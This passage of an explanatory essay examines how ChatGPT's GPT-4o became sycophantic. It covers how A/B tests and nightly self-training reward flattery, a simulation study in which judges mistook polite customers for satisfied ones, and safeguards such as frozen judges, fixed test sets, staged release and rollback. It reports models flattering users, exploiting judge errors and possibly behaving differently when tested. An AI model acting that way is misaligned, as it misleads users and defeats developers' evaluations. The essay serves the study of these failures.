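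The problem may have started before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which reprints the Times investigation, describes emails OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails don't show how common the problem was, but they suggest that restoring an earlier version would not have removed it entirely.

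OpenAI then changed its release rules. The safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Under the new rules, hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality could also block one, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These rules address the specific failure in April, but whether they work depends on how often OpenAI actually delays a popular model because its testers object, which it could only promise to do when it announced them.

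### Why an A/B test is a form of training

Even if OpenAI had never used a thumbs-up as a reward, its A/B tests would still have favoured models that users liked, and the company would have released the winners. Choosing the best of several models is best-of-$n$ sampling with whole models in place of answers, so it can over-optimise in the same way.

Suppose a company builds ten candidates for each release and keeps the one whose users return most often. Usefulness and flattery both bring users back, and the candidates vary equally and independently in the two. On average, the best of ten will score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for returning users, and 1.09 above it in both usefulness and flattery. If the company builds the next ten candidates from the winner, the flattery adds up from release to release, even though no one has trained a model to flatter.

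A/B tests can also reward effects that individual ratings miss. Users give a thumbs-up soon after an answer, while a test that runs for weeks can detect that they have come to depend on the chatbot. This kind of selection restored the long-term incentive in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. They tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. A company could similarly reassign users to different versions at regular intervals. The method worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation, so it isn't dependable.

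A/B tests are still useful for finding faults that appear only in real use. The risk comes from choosing the winning version by a measure that flattery can raise.

### Simulated models that learned every night

GPT-4o's problem appeared after one release. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examines weeks or months of daily updates, using 127 simulations. In each, a small language model worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In most runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in a simulated online store for a customer played by a program. The model took a regular test scored from 0 to 100, and its score began at about 13.

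| Who chose the lessons | Runs | Score on day 14 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that knew the true outcome | 1 | 64 | 61 on day 365 |
| The model itself, after hearing the customer | 5 | 15 | 5 on day 365 |
| A frozen model reading the customer's reaction | 5 | 23 | – |
| A stricter version of that frozen model | 5 | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

When the model judged its own work, its score rose to about 52 in the first week and then fell back. Kongsilp tried other ways of storing what the model had learned, including some meant to preserve earlier learning, but none stopped the decline.

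The less strict frozen judge had a different weakness. Simulated customers sometimes thanked the model warmly for trying but left without buying anything, and the judge misclassified their politeness as approval. Three of the five runs trained on between one and three of these failures on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57. This happened without anyone deliberately giving false feedback.

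The stricter judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. It mistook polite complaints and give-ups for success 1% of the time, compared with 16% for the earlier version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but those four also declined, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. The judge accepted only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the program with access to the true outcome. The shortage of lessons may explain the decline. A run given two lessons a day chosen by that program would help settle the question, but Kongsilp didn't test one.

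Another set of runs used customer-service tasks in which customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. They often thanked it for work it had got wrong, and 80% of the lessons came from failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of test tasks before training and 4% after. When the judge knew the true outcome, the share still fell from 23% to 13%, possibly because about three-quarters of those lessons concerned airlines and the model lost skills in other areas. There were only three runs of each kind, and none without training for comparison.

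These results come from one author working with very small models and simulated customers. In the shop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase rather than choose better products, and a "collapsed" model had stopped buying. A large assistant trained on millions of reactions wouldn't fail because of one polite customer. The later decline may be more relevant to larger systems, because a company that checked its model after two weeks would have concluded that the stricter judge worked.

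### What each safeguard can prevent

Small KL steps can't accumulate if every round's penalty uses the original model as a fixed reference. The Great Wall answers then stay at 27% agreement at $\beta=1$, however many rounds follow. Good changes can't accumulate either, so developers will eventually want to move the reference, which they can do after a thorough evaluation instead of automatically after each update. Even with a fixed reference, the user population can change. If the remaining users like flattery more, the reward for it will grow while the penalty stays the same.

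A frozen judge keeps a model from changing the standard it is assessed by. This makes frozen judges good for measuring drift, provided they can detect the change in question. They are riskier as a source of rewards, because a model trained against a fixed judge eventually exploits its errors. In Kongsilp's runs, the frozen judge scored politeness as approval, and that error could not be corrected because the judge was never updated. A company can reduce this risk by training with one judge and reserving another for tests.

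A fixed set of test questions separates changes in the model from changes in what users ask. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of harmful chatbot behaviour, applies the same questions and judge to 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both came out after the questions became public, so their developers could have trained on them, though that doesn't mean they did. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. *RADE* recommends testing each update on new questions as well as the fixed set. The tests should also include long conversations, since in 229 of *EUDAIMONIA*'s conversations the first violation comes only after the opening exchange.

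Published test results help outsiders only if they describe the model people are using. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models online. Seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders enough information to match a model's replies to the evaluation of that exact version. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that businesses run their own tests and refuse any update that fails, which is possible only if the provider keeps the old version available.

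Staged release limits how many people a bad update reaches and lets developers see how the model behaves in real conversations. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so releasing it to even 1% of them would have reached five million people. Staged release also doesn't help if developers measure the wrong thing. The A/B test of GPT-4o failed because it measured whether users liked the model, and a larger test would have produced the same result with greater statistical confidence. Nor can staged release reveal harm that appears only after the stage ends.

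Rolling back an update restores the model's old weights, but it doesn't undo the update's effects on users or on the data collected from them. Users who left because of the flattery may not return, and those who made bad decisions on the chatbot's advice still face the consequences. The company also has to keep reactions to the withdrawn version out of later training, or the restored model may learn the same behaviour again.

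Rollback works best after a sudden change, when developers know which checkpoint was the last good one. After gradual drift, the previous checkpoint already has most of the fault. In the four-round example, going back one round still leaves the dog in 38% of answers. The developers would have to go back at least two rounds, and would know that only if they had kept the older checkpoints and tested them all on the same questions.
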